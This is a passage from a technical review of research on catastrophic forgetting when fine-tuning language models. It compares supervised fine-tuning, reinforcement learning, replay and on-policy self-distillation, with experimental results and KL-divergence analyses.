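Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in hundreds of runs with a small image network. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. A digit's label only had to have the right parity, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Supervised training used fixed, arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

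Forgetting rose with KL(π₀‖π), the divergence from the starting network to the fine-tuned one, measured only on the digits. A single quadratic curve fit the results from both training methods with an R² of 0.96. Changing the arbitrary labelling made the trade-off between learning and forgetting better or worse, but the results stayed on the same curve. A quadratic fit for the language models had an R² of 0.71. A developer could therefore estimate damage to old abilities without testing any of them.

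Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the nearest fully accurate distribution for each image and drew supervised labels from it. SFT on these labels gave the best trade-off, ahead of reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this experiment, the trade-off depended on how far the labels pulled the model from its starting point, so supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

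Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the image network:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL from the starting to the fine-tuned network | 0.96 |
| KL from the fine-tuned to the starting network | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
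| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |

Some networks did not forget even though their weights changed a lot, while others forgot after small changes. This counts against Wu and colleagues' view that predictable text protects a model by keeping its weight updates small. Their own results for Gemma did not fully support that view either.

Two details weaken the KL result a little. The proof concerns KL(π‖π₀), while the best predictor was the divergence in the other direction, although the two were close here. The fit also includes networks saved partway through training, and KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, which alone would produce some correlation. However, this would also have helped the other measures, and they still predicted forgetting less well.

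Nobody has fully explained why drift on a new task worsens performance on old ones. One clue is that, in the image network, training steps with a larger KL change on digits were more closely aligned with the direction that raises the loss on clothes.

### The role of on-policy data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the tasks the model did not train on, plus competition mathematics and two safety tests.

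The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percentage points. The first number is the gain on the trained task, and the second is the average drop on other tasks. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Trained task | SFT | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |

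When the task was following instructions, SFT improved the model more than GRPO did, but it reduced performance on other tasks eight times as much. On Countdown, a number puzzle, SFT taught the model less and caused more forgetting. Before training, the model's answers to general requests beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. That win rate was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT, which suggests that the SFT model had started answering ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles.

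When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning method, the balance of learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Another research group had credited GRPO's advantage estimate, which compares an answer with the others in its group, with limiting forgetting. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks this estimate, learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but forgot about as little.

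Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different comparison. They tried filtered self-training, which trains a model only on its own correct answers, sampled fresh at every step, without penalising wrong ones. This behaved like GRPO, whereas a method that trained on pairs of right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. The methods that caused less forgetting all trained on text the current model had written.

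### Two bell curves

SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Reverse KL lets the model settle on one part and ignore the rest. At first, this would seem to mean that SFT preserves more of what the model knows.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show how this reasoning can fail. They represented a model as a curve with a tall hump for its existing knowledge and a lower hump for its first rough attempts at a new task. The correct answers formed another hump further away. Under SFT, which learns only from samples of the correct answers, the low hump stretched towards them, and then probability flowed out of the tall hump to fill the new region. By the time the model had covered 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the reinforcement learning simulation, the model learned from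 samples of its own curve. The low hump slid across to the correct answers, and the tall hump barely moved.

The result depends on the model starting with two humps. When it started with only one, it had to move that hump, and its old knowledge with it, to reach the new task. Reinforcement learning then caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). It also began to cause forgetting in the two-hump version when the new task was far from the model's first attempts. The simulation fits tasks that a model can already partly do, which probably include a puzzle made of ordinary arithmetic.

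### A weaker link between KL and forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL rule on their own language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27, well below the 0.71 from the other study, although the two values are not quite comparable because the first is for a straight line and the second is for a curve.

In the published figures for the two smallest models, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. KL was much worse at ranking the two kinds of SFT, one on the 70B model's answers and one on the model's own. The kind with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases. After training on MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a KL of 9.2 and dropped 11.9 points with the 70B model's answers, but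 had a KL of 3.0 and dropped 14.0 points with its own.

Differences in scale between tasks may explain part of the weak correlation. For the supervised models, KL ranged from about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown but never exceeded 50 on MMLU. These figures look like totals over whole answers, which grow with answer length, so pooling the tasks would obscure any relationship they share. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead measured KL per token and found that both safety and helpfulness scores fell as a fine-tuned model moved further from its base.

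### On-policy text with a distant target

Training a model on text it has just written doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the starting model. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a self-distillation method. Both are on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it writes itself. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that also sees extra information, such as a solution, supplies a target for every token. This method learned mathematics faster, raising accuracy on the AIME competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO.

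When the researchers instead trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, the self-distilled model fell back to 34.4% in mathematics and to 9.9% in tool use, where the starting model had scored 48.9%. The model trained with GRPO scored above the starting model in every category at the end of training.

The explanation again concerns the nearest correct distribution, which changes the starting model only as much as a given success rate requires. A teacher that has seen the solution also prefers certain steps, phrases and formats, and the student learns those too. Wang and colleagues prove that these preferences move the student's target further from the starting model, by the sum of the differences they make over all tokens. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), found that the same method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO,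 but only after training on programming alone, so the forgetting may build up mainly over a series of tasks.

### Sampling once or sampling afresh

Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues disagree about how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned on its own correct answers. Both groups had the starting model answer the training questions once, kept the correct answers, and ran ordinary SFT on them. Wu and colleagues found almost no forgetting in Llama 3 8B and a loss of 2 to 8% in Gemma 2 2B. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers and 25.3 points after training on its own Countdown answers. Training on the 70B model's MMLU answers caused a smaller loss of 28.9 points.

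Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by having the model write new answers at the start of every epoch. Two Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, place all these methods on one scale, by the number of training steps between rounds of sampling, with reinforcement learning at one end and one-off sampling at the other. They also point out that self-training with infrequent sampling has worked well in practice, so theory has to explain both outcomes.

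The learning rate could explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues used 1e-4 for their smallest models, five times the rate of Wu and colleagues. Lowering it to 1e-5 reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the new task never reached the same level, even after ten epochs. For their 7B and 8B models they used 5e-6, a quarter of the rate of Wu and colleagues, and SFT still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The rates are also hard to compare, because Wu and colleagues trained a small LoRA correction, while Chen and colleagues apparently trained all the weights.

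LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on human-written programs, its performance on other tasks fell 38.2% with LoRA and 31.9% with full fine-tuning. They didn't compare the two methods on self-output, so LoRA may still reduce forgetting there.

The amount of training differs far more. In Wu and colleagues' MBPP experiment, Llama trained on the 213 programs left after filtering. Chen and colleagues started from 10,000 to 13,000 questions, drew five answers to each and kept every correct one. Even if only two in five were correct, their MMLU set would have held 24,000 answers. Wu and colleagues also kept only the most predictable correct answer, which left the model little to learn. Their Llama gained 2.4 points on MBPP and 3 on competition mathematics. Chen and colleagues compared models after much larger gains, and a model that learns more usually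 has to move further from its starting point.

The severe forgetting is still odd, because filtering the starting model's samples for correctness gives the correct distribution closest to that model. In the image network, SFT on such samples beat reinforcement learning. But the small Llama reached a KL of 52.4 after SFT on its own IFEval answers, compared with 2.6 after GRPO, so training must have moved it well past the distribution it was meant to match.

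Memorisation would explain this. The image network chose among ten labels, so training on labels for many images exposed it to the whole distribution. Five samples cover almost none of the distribution over long texts. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and a model that learns to recite it has a KL divergence of about 36 nats from the starting model. A second epoch over the same answers pushes the model further towards reciting them, much as a second pass made the Qwen model in the trivia experiment give higher probability to its own wording.

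If this is right, new answers in every epoch may help mainly because the model never sees the same answer twice. Chen and colleagues changed both how fresh the text was and how often it was repeated, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* also found that SFT on one-off answers caused more forgetting than continuous on-policy training, but those answers came from a copy of the model that saw extra feedback, which is another difference between the two methods.

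An experiment could separate the effects of repetition and staleness (training on answers from an earlier version of the model) by training copies of one model on the same questions with three kinds of self-output. The first set would contain a few answers per question, repeated in every epoch. The second would contain many more answers, all written before training and each used once. For the third, the current model would write new answers for every epoch. The copies would need to make equal gains on the trained task, and the experiment would need to be run with both a few hundred and several thousand questions. If the second set caused little forgetting, repetition would be the cause. If only the third set limited forgetting, the answers would need to come from the current model. Results so far suggest that repetition and the size of the gain matter more than staleness, but the evidence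 is thin.

*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) may also offer a compromise that needs less compute. It keeps the ordinary SFT loss and uses sampling to make outside training data more on-policy before fine-tuning starts.

### Replaying the model's own text

Reinforcement learning and training on a model's own output reduce forgetting by limiting how far the model moves on the new task. Forgetting happens on the old tasks, but researchers mostly measure drift on the new one because nobody can list everything the model could do before. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) got around this problem by having the model generate its own sample of old material.

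Replay, an older remedy for forgetting, mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. Developers of open models rarely publish that earlier data. Marek and colleagues therefore froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and had it write text at a temperature of 1, with no question or instruction to answer. They then minimised

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

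where the second term grows as the model's predictions on the frozen copy's text change, and λ sets its weight. At the start of training this term has no effect on average, because a model's unaltered samples produce gradients that cancel out. Once the new task has pulled the model away, the same samples pull it back. Text that teaches a model nothing thus makes a good anchor.

A tiny model learned four tasks on three-digit numbers one after another. Ordinary training erased each earlier skill, while replaying the model's own samples prevented the forgetting entirely. With replay, a 205-million-parameter model moved from general web text to mathematical text with little forgetting, and its own samples worked as well as its real pretraining data. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more.

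Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay text from this chat model, they gave it only the marker that opens a document. It generated passages that resemble web pages, such as the abstract of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. When they added a KL penalty on this text during fine-tuning, the model learned Verilog and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge fell only slightly.

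Replaying the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, with ordinary next-token training made Llama forget more than fine-tuning on Verilog alone. A KL penalty on the same text worked well at limiting forgetting. Next-token training teaches the model to imitate the OLMo text, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions on that text close to what they were before fine-tuning.

These results show that a model with an anchor on old material can change a great deal on the new task without forgetting, so staying close to the starting model on that task isn't strictly necessary. The KL rule predicts forgetting when nothing else preserves the old behaviour.

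*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat models that learn a series of tasks. Instead of generating self-output only once, it has the latest version of the model answer a few questions from earlier tasks. A filter removes the bad answers, and the rest join the next training set. Qwen2.5 7B's backward transfer improved from −13.93 to −2.29 with a 1% replay budget and to −0.65 with a 10% budget.

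### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Replay can't help a model learn new data without forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per parameter), could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong replay penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target for Spanish within 100 epochs. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

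This limit may matter in practice because developers who want models that are cheap to run train small ones on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of the evidence comes from models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training loss instead of measuring it. They also mostly tested one new task at a time.

Replay can also reduce the number of training steps. Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but below a certain point, halving it only doubles the number of steps. By mixing the model's own samples into each batch, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and reach the same loss on Spanish much sooner, without most of the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

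## Self-distillation with the correct answer in view

Filtering or replaying a model's own text adds no new answers. Developers often have correct answers from people or stronger models, but training directly on those answers shifts the model towards someone else's wording. A model can also use a correct answer without any training if the answer is in its prompt.

Several methods turn this ability into a training signal. They run the model twice on the same question, once with the answer in the prompt and once without. They then train the copy without the answer, called the student, to match the probabilities of the copy with the answer, called the teacher.

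### Moving a prompt into the weights

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the idea, under the name context distillation, to save space. The researchers had a prompt of fourteen example conversations that made their models more helpful and less toxic, but it took up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can read at once) and required extra computation at every use.

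Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have had a different effect. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 to come next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't start out expecting 64. The researchers therefore minimised

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where p₀ is the starting model, C the prompt and X ordinary text from a large collection. The model learns to continue any text as the starting model would if the prompt came first. The distilled models were about as non-toxic as the prompted ones, though people who talked to both slightly preferred the prompted ones.

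Snell, Klein and Zhong extended this to instructions, explanations and worked examples in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). In one test, the teacher saw a description of the task and the student saw only the raw input. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. In another test, the teacher read a few examples of questions turned into database queries. Distilling the model's outputs after it read them worked 9% better than fine-tuning on the examples directly. This is early evidence that a model can learn more from the outputs it produces after reading an example than from training on the example itself.

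In these methods, as in the rewriting form of SDFT, the student trains on text from the teacher or a collection. That text doesn't change as the student improves, and it may be improbable for a model that sees only the question.

### Letting the student write the text

On-policy distillation avoids both problems. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token after the ones before it. The teacher is usually a separate, stronger model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) penalises each token by the student's log-probability minus the teacher's.

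In one of its examples, a small Qwen model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, while a larger one accounts for the melting. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt a single low score.

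Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested how much this detail speeds up learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The comparison shows how quickly a model can match a better version of itself, but it leaves out the training needed to produce that version.

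The students also needed few questions. In one run, the student wrote 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem over 20 steps and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, and it became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The gradient on unaltered samples should average to zero, but each batch is finite, so each step moves the weights a little at random, and the next batch still comes from the original model rather than the updated one. Distillation has less of this noise because the penalty on a sampled token is exactly zero when the teacher and student give it the same probability. A fixed teacher also pulls the student back if it drifts.

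The company used this pull to repair a damaged model. Training on internal documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat data was mixed into the training, the model scored 79% on following instructions and 36% on company questions. The researchers then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts, which brought the scores to 83% on following instructions and 41% on company questions.

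Large developers now use on-policy distillation routinely. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way with more than ten specialised teachers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher offers abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.

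### A training step of on-policy SDFT

On-policy SDFT combines the two ideas. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the model itself as the teacher, with a correct answer in its prompt, so they need no stronger model. Two of them had earlier linked forgetting to KL drift, and the group designed the method to limit that drift.

Each training example consists of a question x and a demonstration c, which is a correct answer from a person or another model. The student receives only the question and writes an answer y. The teacher receives the question, the demonstration, and an instruction to answer in its own way and include its thinking. It doesn't write anything, however. It reads the student's answer and calculates, at every position, the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities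 towards the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

After each step, the teacher's weights also move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's. A teacher with frozen weights gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, since small random changes fed back into the targets.

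For the question with four possible answers, A to D, the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. B and D are both correct, and a person has written D. A teacher with D in its context may use it to identify the correct result but still give a higher probability to its own wording, with, say, 0.95 for B, 0.02 for D, 0.02 for A and 0.01 for C. A student that matches this teacher is right 97% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.06 nats, compared with 6.91 nats for a student that learns to repeat D.

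The student also learns from its own mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only the partial solutions in the dataset, so after an early mistake it may have to continue from text unlike anything it trained on. In self-distillation, the teacher scores everything the student wrote, including the tokens after a wrong step.

### The demonstration as a reward

Shenfeld and colleagues also show that the method is a form of reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty for leaving the current model π_k, the best new model is π_k reweighted by the reward, so anyone who knew that best model could work backwards to the reward. They assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is a good approximation to it, which gives

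$$r(y, x, c) = \ln \pi(y \mid x, c) - \ln \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

An answer's reward is positive if the demonstration makes the answer more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. In the example, the rewards are −3.40 for A, +1.15 for B, −2.29 for C and +3.00 for D. D has the highest reward, but the student writes it only once in a thousand times. Most of the signal comes from A, which the student writes six times in ten. The reward also splits into one term per token, so no one has to define success or score whole answers.

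The equivalence holds only at the current model, so the reward has to be recalculated after every update. If it stayed fixed, a student that maximised it would end up always answering D. With recalculation, the reward for an answer is zero once the student gives it the same probability as the teacher does.

The theory uses reverse KL, with the student's distribution first, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked better in practice. This is probably because reverse KL has little effect on tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the student gives a useful token a probability of 0.001 and its only rival 0.999, while the teacher gives each 0.5. Forward KL pushes the useful token's score up by 0.499, and reverse KL by only 0.007. With forward KL, the reward interpretation only approximates what training does.

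### How good the informed teacher is

The method depends on the teacher being right and close to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model reads descriptions of software tools and must choose the correct call for a request. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose the correct call for 42% of requests without help and for 100% with the demonstration in its prompt.

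A model could reach 100% by copying, so the researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. They also measured the KL divergence from the starting model, which was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher had used the answer without adopting all of its wording. However, the 0.68 figure is for the teacher, which is the training target, and a trained student could end up closer to the starting model or further from it.

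The student's performance depends heavily on what the teacher's prompt contains. To test learning of new facts, the researchers wrote questions about natural disasters of 2025 that Qwen could not have known about. The student answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct when the teacher's prompt contained both the relevant article and the answer, and 75% when it contained only the article. SFT on the question-answer pairs reached 80%.

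### Results against ordinary fine-tuning

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on one skill at a time. Each table cell gives the accuracy on the new skill, then the average over six general tests. "SFT, then repair" follows SFT with the Thinking Machines procedure of distilling from the original model on general prompts.

| Training method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
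| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with on-policy SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT on all three skills and lost at most one point on average across the general tests. But after training on chemistry, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT, compared with 35.3 with SFT. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT but lost each one with SFT once training on the next began.

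The model trained with on-policy SDFT also stayed ahead of the original when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem. In Strozzi's self-training experiment, by contrast, the original model overtook the trained one when both had 64 attempts. So the SDFT model had apparently learned something from the demonstrations beyond giving its most likely answers more often.

Demonstrations without reasoning are a particular problem for models that think at length before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response length from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, because the model learned to imitate short answers. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

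Two other students trained on the same teacher's saved outputs, to test whether the student needs to write the text itself. One learned the sampled answers with SFT, and the other matched the teacher's probabilities on them. Both did better on tool use than ordinary SFT but worse than on-policy SDFT. This comparison covers only one task, and saved text differs from the student's own text in two ways, since the teacher wrote it and it stays the same between epochs. The evidence favours on-policy training but doesn't show which difference matters more.

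### Costs, model size and copied phrases

On-policy SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and about four times the wall-clock time, because the student writes a new answer for every example. It is "faster" only in that the model learns more from the same examples.

The method also needs a model that reads demonstrations well. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but four points better with the 7-billion model and seven points better with the 14-billion model. This suggests that larger models would gain more, but the evidence comes from one family of models and one task.

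Because the teacher stays near the student's usual way of writing, it is also poorly suited to teaching a very different style. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out long reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning can make such changes, but it causes more forgetting.

Students also copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher. A teacher with an article in its prompt tends to begin with something like "Based on the text", and the student sometimes does the same, although it has no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a small grading model on text the model wrote with an expert's feedback in view, and handles the same problem by discarding any text that mentions the feedback. The trained grader closed about 80% of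 the gap to the expert, whether it had seen the expert's full reasoning or only the feedback.

### Learning from feedback

When no demonstration exists, the extra information can be an error message. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the method, called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), has the model answer first and then adds feedback on that answer to the teacher's prompt. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model's program includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher, which is the same model with this feedback in its prompt, gives a low probability to the few tokens that contain the mistake and about the same probability as before to the rest.

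The reward for each token has the same form as in SDFT, with the feedback f in place of the demonstration:

$$A_t = \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score. If every answer in the group fails, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing. SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

SDPO learned faster than GRPO in several direct comparisons. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated answers. On chemistry questions, the model reached 73.2% within one hour of training with SDPO, compared with 65.9% in one hour and 74.5% in five with GRPO. On biology questions, however, GRPO was ahead after five hours, 59.9% to 56.8%.

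### Forgetting and collapse under SDPO

*Denser ≠ Better*, which found that SDPO forgets more than GRPO over a series of tasks, also traced part of the problem to the teacher. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and varied how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's. The large gain on AIME, to 56.4%, came with a frozen teacher. Accuracy reached only 34.4% when the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every step. In the series of four tasks, the model with the fast-moving teacher collapsed after the third task, and its scores stayed near zero.

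A teacher that is continually updated toward the student can pick up a random quirk from it, reinforce that quirk in the student at every token, and then copy the stronger version. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by updating the teacher only once every ten steps. Moving the teacher 40% of the way to the student each time, about as far as ten updates of 5% would, brought AIME accuracy to 55.0%. Replacing the teacher with a full copy of the student every ten steps gave 57.5%, slightly better than never updating it. Updating the teacher therefore helps as long as it stays fixed for a while between updates.

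This partly conflicts with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that a slowly moving teacher beats a frozen one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which introduced a similar method for reasoning at about the same time, keeps the teacher frozen for stability and to stop the student from moving too far from the starting model. The best update rate for the teacher seems to depend on the task, and Wang and colleagues found no single rate that worked best on all their tasks.

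The comparison with GRPO is imperfect because SDPO ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, following SDPO's recommended settings, and used four times as many questions per step. A high learning rate causes a lot of forgetting by itself, so some of the damage probably comes from larger steps. But the higher rate can't explain the collapse, because SDPO with a frozen teacher used the same rate and didn't collapse.

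The researchers reversed some of the damage by averaging the weights from before and after mathematics training. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to its original 62.9%, but the model lost part of its gain in mathematics.

### A teacher with no reason to doubt

Self-distillation with the correct answer in view can lower the scores of models that reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of each model, given the full solution, as its teacher. All five then scored worse than before on three competitions, with up to 38,912 tokens allowed for each answer. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8% on average and Qwen3-1.7B from 37.2% to 30.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think lost less than a point.

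They separated the effect of distillation from the effect of the solution by training Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Its own copy, with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped only when it could not read the solution. All these runs limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, so the limit can't explain why only some of them did harm. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less damage than giving it the full solution.

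A plausible explanation is that a teacher that knows the solution has no reason to hesitate, while a student that doesn't know it often needs to. Kaur and colleagues scored one correct answer in which the student changed course at the word "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did, even though changing course was part of reaching the right result. Training with a Qwen3-8B teacher that had the solution reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, compared with 3.8 after training with the teacher without the solution.

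Letting the teacher read the full solution also reduced the share of forks, the positions where several continuations are plausible, from about 8% to about 3.5% for a thinking model. The share barely changed for a similar model that answers directly. This may be why the damage appeared mainly with long answers. When the test allowed only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached answers sooner. With 32,000 tokens or more, the originals used the extra room to check their work and change course, and the trained models used less of it.

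These measurements don't show that lost hesitation caused the lower scores. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to showing this, with an experiment that fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own reasoning texts, written without expressions of uncertainty. All four scored lower on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 50% to 30%, but that is six of 30 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that models may then confidently give wrong answers.

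The improvement in Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions doesn't contradict this. The reference answers there contained no reasoning, so they were closer to the final-answer prompts that did less harm, and medical questions may need less trial and error than competition mathematics. Kaur and colleagues didn't test forgetting over a series of tasks, which is the main purpose of on-policy SDFT. Their results are the strongest evidence against using the method to improve reasoning that is already strong. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, which tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning improved only under narrow conditions, and otherwise the models wrote longer answers without benefit, got worse or collapsed.

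### How the prompt affects drift

The argument for the method assumes that a teacher made from the same model keeps the student close to the model's original output distribution. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), for example, describes the teacher's targets as staying within the model's native distribution. But the demonstration in the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's output distribution.

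Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how far different prompts move the student. They trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with a frozen teacher, on logic puzzles, questions that require combining several facts, and hard math problems. The teacher saw a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question with no answer. This text came from a larger Qwen model or from Qwen2.5 itself, with or without a program to check its answers.

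The student's drift from the starting model depended more on the kind of text than on its author. Changing the kind typically changed the KL divergence per token by a factor of 7.2, while changing the author changed it by a factor of 1.4. Over whole answers, the factors were 2.8 and 1.25. Worked solutions to the logic puzzles moved the student furthest per token, by as much as 4.1 nats, which is hard to reconcile with staying in the model's own distribution. But those students gave answers of about five tokens, so their total drift was smaller than for some long mathematical answers with little drift per token.

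Forgetting was mild, with the average score on five general tests never falling by more than 3.0 points. Drift per token hardly predicted the change in that average (rank correlation −0.19), while drift over whole answers predicted it better (−0.48). This is weak evidence against the KL account, because each condition had only one training run and there was little forgetting to explain, but it suggests that results depend on how researchers measure drift.

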